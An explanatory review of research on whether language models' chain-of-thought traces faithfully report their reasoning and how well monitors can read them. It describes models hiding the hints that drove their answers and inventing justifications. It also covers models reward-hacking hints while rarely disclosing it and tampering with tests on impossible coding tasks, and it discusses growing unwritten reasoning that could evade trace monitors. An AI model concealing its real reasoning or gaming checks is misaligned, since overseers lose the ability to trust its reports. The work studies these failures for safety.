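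On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so this model's text lagged behind its activations even on some hard questions.

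The researchers call reasoning performative when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were undecided. When R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave one option more than 90% before the trace began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about a line of Python code, the probe also rose to 90% for one option. But at step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, which has different syntax, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. An early favorite can therefore change, and checking it in writing can be worthwhile. Some lag in the monitor is also expected, because it had to wait for the text to commit to an answer.

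Boppana and colleagues also examined steps where a model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realization. If these were only for show, they should be just as common when the model is confident throughout. In R1's MMLU traces, they made up 2.0% of the steps in responses where the probe started at 90% or higher and stayed there, and 4.5% in the others. The researchers write in their summary that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a rate about twice as high supports only a weaker claim. They also found no consistent link between when the probe shifted and when the model wrote that it was reconsidering.

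If later steps add little, the model can stop early. The paper reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. When R1 stopped once the probe reached 95% confidence, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, shortened traces by up to 55% in a similar way. They found that reasoning usually crosses a sharp boundary, often in a single step, after which further steps don't change the answer's probability. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) instead reports that the few steps that affect the answer are often mixed in with steps that don't, and stopping early would not remove the ones in between.

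Probes can also mislead, because just before a model names an option, its activations must contain what it needs to write that name, whether or not it will choose the option. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained one set of probes to predict the next option a model would mention and another to predict its final answer. They tested the probes on Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before the model first mentioned a wrong option in an artificial reasoning task. The probes identified that option 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance.

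On MMLU, however, Han and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3-8B. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option, even before the model had mentioned any option by letter. This supports Boppana and colleagues' finding that models often have a likely answer to such questions early on, but it does not establish when that answer becomes final. Han and colleagues could not determine why the two tasks gave opposite results.

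### Predicting the answer before the trace begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer before the model had written anything. They used five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of them trained as a reasoning model, and four tasks with two possible answers. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt and calculated the difference between the averages for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no":

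$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

The probe scores a new question by how closely the model's activations on it point in the direction $w$. The last column of the Gemma 2 9B table is the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
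| Judging social behavior | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was weakest on logical deduction, the task where the trace helped most. It scored only 0.69 to 0.78 there in the other four models. The models apparently worked out many of these answers while writing the trace.

To test whether the direction $w$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations at every token the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than a random change of the same size did. Sometimes the model invented a reason for the new answer. For example, it wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and then accepted a sentence about him that it had previously called implausible. In other cases the model stated correct facts but drew a conclusion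 that did not follow from them. Cox and colleagues take these cases as evidence that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. But they also changed the activations at the answer tokens, so they may have pushed the model directly toward the word "yes" or "no". In the one reasoning model they tried, the probe had some success, but adding the direction rarely changed the answer.

They also tested directly whether answers depended on the trace by editing traces that had led to correct answers. Replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of the answers for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Traces with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer had more effect, changing more than half of every model's answers in the anachronism task. These models didn't need a trace to spot anachronisms, but they often followed a misleading one. Removing a trace and corrupting it can therefore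 give opposite impressions of how much the same model depends on it.

On the sports task, the probe could predict Gemma 2 9B's answers very well in advance, yet replacing the trace with dots changed 52% of them. The dots may have confused the model, which did much better when told to answer directly. Still, the contents of the trace can evidently change even a predictable answer.

### Training on traces from the wrong problem

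Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Semantics* that training a model on irrelevant traces does not necessarily make it worse, although it should if the content of the traces matters. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed each square that it considered or finished with. A program could replay a trace and detect any illegal operation.

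For a second set of models, they shuffled the traces, pairing each maze and its correct solution with a search through a different maze. They did this for mazes without loops and for cave-like mazes, with 500,000 examples of each. The table shows how often each model found a valid path in new mazes of the kind it had trained on.

| Training data | Mazes without loops | After reinforcement learning | Cave-like mazes | After reinforcement learning |
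|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 98.5% |

The models with irrelevant traces did at least as well as those with correct ones, although they never produced a valid trace. Reinforcement learning improved the cave model trained on correct traces, but the share of its correct solutions that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

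When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled some of the traces, accuracy fell and then rose as the share of shuffled traces increased. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. *Position* (2025), a paper from the same group, argues that calling such traces "reasoning" or "thinking" creates false confidence in them.

The experiment shows that training traces can help even if they make no sense to people. It is much weaker evidence about whether an answer depends on an ordinary trace. A model trained on irrelevant traces learns not to rely on their content and may use the extra tokens as filler while it computes something else, whereas a model trained on relevant traces can learn to use their content. Irrelevant reasoning did not help Qwen3 models in the lock task, and training on placeholder tokens did not help Llama in Countdown. However, Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly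 similar results when they fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-8B on mazes, so their finding is not limited to models trained from scratch.

A correct answer after an invalid trace is also limited evidence that the model didn't rely on the trace. The checker rejects a trace of thousands of tokens for a single illegal operation, which the model may not have needed. For the model trained on correct traces in mazes without loops, 97.7% of correct solutions to familiar problems came with a valid trace. In a separate experiment with less training data, the figure fell from 87.9% for problems of familiar length to 51.8% for the longest. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found a similar change in artificial math word problems, where 0.5% of correct answers had an invalid trace when the problem took 15 operations and 31.6% did when it took 23. Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the invalid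 traces, though, because the model trained on correct traces in cave-like mazes had its lowest share of valid traces on that same kind of maze.

### When dependence is high

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets three demanding conditions for showing that an answer depends on the visible trace. Changing a relevant step should change the answer, the same number of tokens without that content should not have the same effect, and the model should not have settled on the answer before writing the trace. The lock task meets the first two conditions, since swapping Qwen3-8B's traces changed its commands and rows of dots did not help it. R1's traces come closer to meeting the third condition on GPQA-Diamond than on MMLU.

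The answer tends to depend less on the written steps when a model can recall it or work it out in a few forward passes. It depends more on them when the model has to build the answer up in stages, as in algebra and logical deduction. A small model may therefore need written steps for a question that a large model can answer without them. Dependence can also be high when there is no right answer to return to, as with Hao and colleagues' lists. Reasoning models often recover from a single error in the steps, but they do so by writing more text.

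The size of the edit also matters. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) tested chemistry models by corrupting claims about functional groups, the parts of a molecule that largely determine how it reacts. Corrupting these claims in the trace changed 1% to 11% of the answers, while corrupting the same kind of information in the input changed 16% to 78%. In the lock task, reversing only the statements about a file's lock had almost no effect on whether the model moved the file, but exchanging the whole trace for one that also contained a different plan had a large effect. An experiment that edits one fact can therefore find little dependence on the trace, even if the model would follow a different plan written there.

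## Whether the written steps report what produced the answer

Editing a trace can show that an answer depends on it, but not that the trace is faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition, under which an explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the model's true reasoning process. A faithful trace therefore reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. Nobody can read a model's whole reasoning process from its activations, so researchers usually test whether a trace reports one factor they already know about.

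### Truth, completeness and prediction

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with three other properties. A trace is true if its statements about the problem are correct, complete if it leaves out nothing that mattered, and useful for prediction if a reader can tell from it what the model is doing or will do.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an invented example of a trace that is partly false but still informative in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). A model faces a math problem that is too hard for it, but the prompt contains the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model tries the problem and fails. It then writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 and 2, adds 7 to 16, and answers 23. The arithmetic is correct, and the trace includes every step from the clue to the answer. The statement about the dream is false, so the trace misreports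 where the numbers came from, but a reader who has never seen the clue can still easily tell that the model did not solve the problem.

A trace can also omit the factor that decided the answer even though every statement in it is true. Suppose a model picks option D because the prompt mentions that a professor favors it, but its trace gives only correct facts about chemistry that support D. Nobody could predict from that trace that a different opinion from the professor would have changed the answer.

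Researchers disagree about whether an omission like this makes a trace unfaithful. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* calls a trace unfaithful whenever the model leaves out information relevant to its decision. Zaman and Srivastava would call some of these traces incomplete instead.

### The hint test

Researchers can be fairly sure of one factor behind an answer if they put it there themselves. The usual test has four steps:

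1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask again with a hint that favors a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D."
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They check whether the trace mentions the hint.

The result is the share of switched answers whose trace mentions the hint:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers with a mention}}{\text{all switched answers}}.$$

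Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar cases that differed in a biasing feature, which affected the answers but did not appear in the traces. One such feature was a pattern in where the correct answers were placed in the worked examples.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome raised these rates modestly before they leveled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones,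 so the models weren't leaving out the hints to keep their traces short.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. The share of hints that a model mentioned ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models mentioned only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, but 53.9% of those that cited a professor. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's overall rate therefore depends heavily on which hints the researchers chose.

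The hint test works less well on models that ignore hints, because they rarely switch their answers and so leave few cases to examine. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes an Anthropic report saying that Claude Opus 4 used the hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings almost never.

### What counts as a mention

A model might write "The professor says D, but I should check" and then argue for D on other grounds. The trace then includes the hint, but not the fact that it decided the answer. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young examined how much such cases matter by applying three judging methods to the same 10,276 switched answers.

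| Method | Share judged faithful |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% |
| Keyword search, then a panel of language models | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint carried weight in the reasoning | 69.7% |

For Qwen3.5-27B, the last two methods differed by 30.6 percentage points. For two other models, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the higher faithfulness rate, so the choice of method can also change which model looks more faithful. The methods hardly agreed on some hints. For the hint that gave a professor's opinion, one measure of agreement was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues used yet another classifier, so a difference between their 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and a later figure may come from the method of judging.

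*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the traces and the final answers separately for keywords. The table covers 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option that the hint favored.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would miss the hint in about two thirds of these cases, and in most of those the trace contained a sign of it. This matters for commercial products, where users usually don't see the raw trace. The models differed greatly. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint, although 93% of its traces did. When Qwen3.5-27B mentioned a hint in its trace, it usually mentioned it in its answer too.

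The keyword counts for traces are probably too high. Keywords such as "consistent", "pattern", "source" and "evaluation" can easily occur in ordinary reasoning about a science question, and a trace of thousands of tokens has many more chances to contain one than a short answer does. The search can also miss paraphrases, which leaves some mentions uncounted. For the professor's opinion, the keyword search found a mention in 97.5% of traces, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged only 53.9% of nearly the same cases faithful. Most of that gap presumably comes from traces that mention the professor but not that the opinion swayed the answer.

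### Ordinary questions

Hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from the influences it meets in normal use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for hidden influences without adding hints. They asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as whether one film came out before another, and then asked the same question with the two things swapped. A model that answers yes to both questions, or no to both, contradicts itself.

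In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. It answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, although the facts it had used for the first question imply yes.

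Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean toward yes or no across that whole group of questions, and this lean had to lead to the wrong answer on the question the model answered less accurately.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
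|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

A larger thinking limit did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It declined at least once to give a definite answer on 27.1% of the questions with the smaller limit and on 6.5% with the larger one. With the larger limit, it sometimes invented reasons for answering yes or no.

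The low rates do not mean that more than 99% of these models' traces are faithful, because the test detects only a preference for yes or no that is strong enough to reverse an answer. It misses hidden influences that lead to the right answer. The test may also count some pairs whose traces are faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question could change which facts the model recalls, and those facts could determine the answer in the way the trace describes. They think rationalization is more likely, partly because probes could detect some of the bias before the reasoning began.

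They also found false accounts of the reasoning in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had to find every whole number $n$ for which an equation has a solution. It tried a single set of values for $n=2$, which failed. It then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every $n$ from 2 upward. The final answer was correct, but the written steps contained no such examination.

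### Calculations done, invented and worked backward

Researchers who use only text have to infer the hidden influence from changes in the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to observe it in the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They approximated parts of the network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognizable concept, and traced which features influenced one another and the output. To check the result, they suppressed some of these features in the original model. They found that the written steps related to the computation in a different way in each of three short math problems.

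| Problem | What the model wrote | What the activations indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | The correct root | The model computed the square root of 64 |
| Cosine of 23,423 | That it had used a calculator | No sign of a calculation, so probably a guess |
| Cosine of 23,423, which the model will then multiply by 5; the user says the final answer is 4 | That the cosine is 0.8 | The model divided 4 by 5 |

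In the last case, the written steps go from a cosine of 0.8 to a final answer of 4, but the model had worked backward from the 4 suggested in the prompt to get 0.8. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. Suppressing the model's features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved its output away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggested answer, the model's steps changed to lead to the new one. In the square root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

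These examples show that the same model can produce both faithful and unfaithful traces on similar problems, but they don't show how often each happens. The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose these problems with a clear idea of what they might find. They also could not rule out that the model calculated the cosine it appeared to guess, in a way their method missed. They did not learn why the model used the suggested answer.

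Other researchers have used activations to detect unfaithful traces on a larger scale. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes that could recognize when a model was rationalizing a hinted answer, even when the text gave little sign of it and even before the trace began. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, compared a classifier based on activations with a language model that judged only the text. On five sets of labeled traces from a Qwen3 model, the classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 0.75 and the text judge's averaged 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. The classifier had the advantage of training on labeled examples, but the text judge's low score still suggests that unfaithful traces often look much like faithful ones.

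### What the hint test does and does not establish

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that researchers should not treat a trace as an explanation of a model's behavior without further checks. It estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought treat traces this way. Much of the evidence for this kind of distrust comes from hint tests. The argument is that a faithful trace would mention a hint that changed the answer, so a trace that leaves it out is unfaithful, and people therefore can't rely on traces to learn what drives a model.

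METR challenges the assumption that the hint changed the answer. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second prompt had contained a hint to the correct answer, a hint test would have counted those 16 as switches caused by the hint and marked the model down for not mentioning a hint it had not used. METR says Anthropic's later work corrected for random guesses among all the options, but not for guesses made after the model rules some out.

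Zaman and Srivastava dispute that a faithful trace has to mention the hint. They argue that a short text can't include everything that affected a computation spread across a large network, so an omission may only mean that the trace is incomplete. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers came with no mention. They then had each model answer the same question many times, to see whether a mention would eventually appear. If $n$ of the attempts end in the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does so is

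$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over the questions. For the professor's opinion, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B with 16 attempts, though it stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. It hardly rose for hints in metadata or for marks placed next to an option.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the score rises with $k$ whenever a model mentions the hint at all. If a model mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces on every question, its score for 16 attempts would be about 0.89, but a person who read one trace would still miss the hint most of the time. Zaman and Srivastava also replaced traces that omitted the hint with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and they count those traces as faithful by this test. But the changes are evidence that the answers depend on the traces, and an answer can depend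 on a trace that conceals the answer's source, as with the invented cosine of 0.8. Zaman and Srivastava are still right on their main point that failing to mention one factor does not show that the steps a trace does report are false.

### Clues that take work to use

METR mainly disputes the last step of this argument, that a model's omission of a hint is reason to distrust its traces in general. The hints in the earlier tests took almost no work to use. A model can read that a professor favors D and choose D in a single forward pass, so it has little need to write about the hint. METR therefore made the hints harder to use. One, a note on a code change, gave the answer as the length of a string plus 4,002. To use it, the model has to count the string's 54 characters and add 4,002, which gives 4,056.

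METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The problems had whole-number answers instead of multiple-choice options, which made guessing impractical. METR used only problems that the model had failed in all 10 attempts without a clue. It also measured how often each model could work out a clue when it had to answer immediately.

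The models did much worse under a strict standard of faithfulness than under a relaxed one. The strict standard requires a model to acknowledge that it used a clue, which the models did not do reliably, even with difficult clues. The relaxed standard requires only that the model show every major step of working out the clue, as in the dream example. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without a reasoning trace, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard, and it was not sure about those.

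METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the prompt, and had it judge whether a model had used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it had not. It detected about 99% of clue use even for the easiest clues, where the traces were often unfaithful. A solution that skips most of the mathematics looks suspicious even if the trace never mentions a clue.

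These figures probably overstate how well a monitor would do in practice. METR firmly instructed the models to use the clues, which may have made them write about the clues more. The runs with a clue all used problems the model could not solve, while the runs without one all used problems it sometimes could, so the judge may have relied partly on difficulty to tell them apart. METR itself calls clue use a strained stand-in for dangerous behavior.

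Results from other models offer some support. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot found that 11 models from six families unfaithfully followed simple hints at well above the baseline rate, but hints that required computation at close to it. This extends an earlier result by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

METR's reply doesn't overturn the original finding for influences that require little reasoning. METR gives examples such as answering to please the user and considering a protected characteristic when reviewing a résumé, and says these may not be detectable in the trace. The reply is strongest for behavior that requires planning or calculation, and it applies to fewer behaviors as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

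### The trace as working state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, reject the idea that a trace is an explanation. They compare the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. Between wipes, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write whatever helps in the next interval, which may leave out most of the thinking and use private abbreviations. An observer who read the board as an account of that thinking could easily misunderstand it.

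A chain-of-thought trace carries results from one forward pass to the next, but it doesn't have to describe the computation that produced them.

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 can use those numbers to calculate the next, 42. The program needs the list for the calculation, but someone who sees only the list does not learn the rule. The program could also add 10 to every number it stores and subtract it again before each calculation. The list would then read 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which would work just as well but mislead anyone who assumed these were the numbers used in the calculation.

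This account helps explain why the hint tests and METR's experiments had such different results. A model can use a professor's opinion without copying it into the trace because the opinion is already in the prompt, but it may have to write down the length of a string, which isn't in the prompt, to use it in a later step.

The claim that a trace leaves out most of the computation follows from how the model works, but the claim about private meanings is only a possibility, and there is evidence against it in some cases. When Lanham and colleagues changed a percentage in a trace, for example, the model used the new number just as a human reader would. A trace can also serve as working state and still faithfully report the main steps, as the written arrangements do in the cup problem. In the square root problem, the written result and the computation agreed, although Levy and colleagues write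 as if research had already shown that traces are not faithful explanations.

### Prediction as a separate standard

People who supervise a model often want to know whether it is cheating on a test or about to do something harmful, and don't need a full account of its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), a paper OpenAI published in December 2025, therefore measures how accurately a monitor can predict a particular property of a model's behavior. That accuracy depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a monitor that can't read French can't use a faithful trace written in French.

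They use three kinds of test:

- **Intervention tests** change the prompt and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. In one, the model judges whether the author of an anecdote behaved badly, and the researchers vary whether the user is that author.
- **Process tests** use problems that have only a few known solutions. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and experts listed three ways to find it using the theory of relativity. If the model answers correctly, the monitor has to find one of these methods in the trace.
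- **Outcome-property tests** use situations in which the result reveals the behavior. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes all the tests anyway, the model must have tampered with them.

The score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate, TPR) by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears (the true negative rate, TNR):

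$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Unlike some common measures, the score doesn't change just because one model cheats more often than another, which makes comparisons between models fairer.

Process tests have no clear negative cases, since a model can use a valid method and still make an arithmetic mistake, so they count only the TPR. Intervention tests need another adjustment because a model may choose the hinted answer without being influenced. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. At least

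$$\frac{0.85-0.25}{0.85} \approx 71\%$$

of the hinted answers must be due to the hint, and a monitor that flags that share gets full marks for sensitivity. In Guan and colleagues' example, the model actually follows the hint in 80% of all attempts and guesses in the rest, so the hint accounts for 94% of the hinted answers. A monitor could then miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full marks. The researchers recommend tasks in which the model rarely gives the hinted answer on its own, which makes this problem smaller.

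Guan and colleagues varied how much effort models put into reasoning and found that longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Monitors that saw only the trace did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful traces were longer, but the two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues compared faithful and unfaithful traces on hinted questions, while Guan and colleagues compared levels of reasoning effort across many tasks. A model that reasons for longer may be more likely to write down something informative, though a long trace does not guarantee that it has.

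OpenAI's paper summary *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is then easier to monitor but costs more to run. Asking the model afterward whether it had used the hint, or done anything questionable, also helped with monitoring. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning trace it wrote before replying, rather than from the reply.

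Guan and colleagues examined two reinforcement learning runs and found no noticeable overall drop in monitorability, although it fell considerably partway through one of them. Results from 2026 are less reassuring. The monitors in the Guan study were all OpenAI models, which may have interpreted traces from other OpenAI models more easily. Scores also varied a good deal between tasks. They were very low in the anecdote test, where the influence was the user's own stake or opinion, which a model can act on without working anything out in writing.

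## Reasoning that is not written down

A monitor that reads traces can find only the reasoning written in them. How much reasoning a model can leave out depends on its no-CoT ability, which is how hard a problem it can solve without writing a trace. This ability grew fairly steadily for years, then jumped in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### Measuring what a model can do without writing

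Researchers often express no-CoT ability as a time horizon. They collect problems, estimate how long each one takes a person, and make the model answer immediately. They then fit a curve to its successes and failures:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{a}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model solves a problem that takes a person time $t$, and $a$ determines how quickly this chance falls as $t$ increases. The horizon $h$ is the time at which the chance is 50%. With $h = 18.7$ minutes and $a = 0.554$, one of several estimates for Astra, the model would solve about 80% of problems that take a person a minute and a half, and about 26% of those that take two hours.

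The minutes measure how hard the problem is for people, not how long the model works. A problem that takes a student half an hour of algebra may take a model much less computation if it has learned a shortcut.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, measured Astra's horizon on competition mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the September result as 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned in September that its estimate might be too high because of contamination, meaning that some of the problems may have been in the training data. It published further results on December 2. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got beyond about 6. Both sets of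 results show a large jump, nearly ninefold in September and about sevenfold in December.

The jump also broke the trend that Ward, Gould and Woodruff reported in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in which the horizon had doubled roughly every year. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

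### Astra on a wider set of tasks

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the same project's tests to Astra. The researchers chose its lowest reasoning setting and told it to begin its reply with the final answer. Astra produced no hidden reasoning tokens. The table compares its accuracy with GPT-5.5's on some of the 37 benchmarks, with both models answering without a reasoning trace.

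| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| N-hop lookup (following a chain of references) | 63% | 100% |
| Sally-Anne (what a character believes) | 59% | 99% |
| Test-case prediction (code) | 54% | 98% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic puzzles on a grid) | 3% | 15% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to context tracking. In a lookup chain, each entry gives the next entry to look up, so each step must be finished before the next can begin. Astra made no mistakes even on chains of ten. The Sally-Anne benchmark is named after a psychology experiment in which someone moves an object while another character is away. To say where that character thinks the object is, a model has to distinguish the object's real location from what the character has seen.

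The comparison slightly favors Astra, because the researchers gave it a new prompt that helped it answer without reasoning. They also took one answer per question from Astra and eight from GPT-5.5, though they doubt either difference matters much.

Turning these scores into a single horizon is harder, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks and the collection has few tasks long enough for it to fail. The curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks has a horizon of 150 minutes and $a = 0.276$. Taken literally, the curve implies that Astra, without writing down any reasoning, would solve about 27% of tasks that take a person 96 hours.

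To avoid this, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. That lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. When a reader asked for evidence for the assumption, one of the researchers pointed to the short puzzles that Astra already fails. Those failures make a score of zero on very long tasks believable, but they don't settle how many such tasks a fair collection should contain. The median estimate ranges from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, depending on the number and length of those tasks.

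The researchers' overall guess of 15 to 40 minutes is therefore partly a judgment. Their result for competition mathematics is more reliable because Astra's score of 77% isn't close to either 0% or 100%. The horizon for mathematics is about 24 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 41, which supports AISI's figures.

Astra's 30-minute horizon in mathematics doesn't show how long a plan the model could make without writing it down, because its horizon varied widely between kinds of problem. It was only about a minute and a half for sudoku and 15 seconds for KenKen. One commenter on the post argued that even 4 minutes would be enough for a person to think about escaping and about which harmless-looking actions might help, but the mathematics result doesn't show that the model could plan for that long either.

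### Filler tokens

Filler tokens can let a model do more unwritten reasoning by giving it more positions to compute in. For example, a prompt might end with the numbers from 1 to 100 after the question. The numbers carry no information about the answer, but the network computes another set of activations at each one, and attention at the last position can draw on all of these activations.

This extra computation is parallel. When a model chooses a token itself, that token can carry results from the upper layers back to the bottom layer. Filler can't do this because the software supplies it in advance. In circuit terms, filler makes the computation wider but no deeper. It could let a model try several approaches side by side, for example, but not take one approach through more dependent steps than its layers allow.

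The models in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* learned to use filler only with training data designed for the purpose. Recent commercial models can benefit from it without such preparation. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, adding a list of counting numbers changed Astra's accuracy as follows, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Without filler | 10 numbers | 100 numbers | 500 numbers | 1,000 numbers |
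|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
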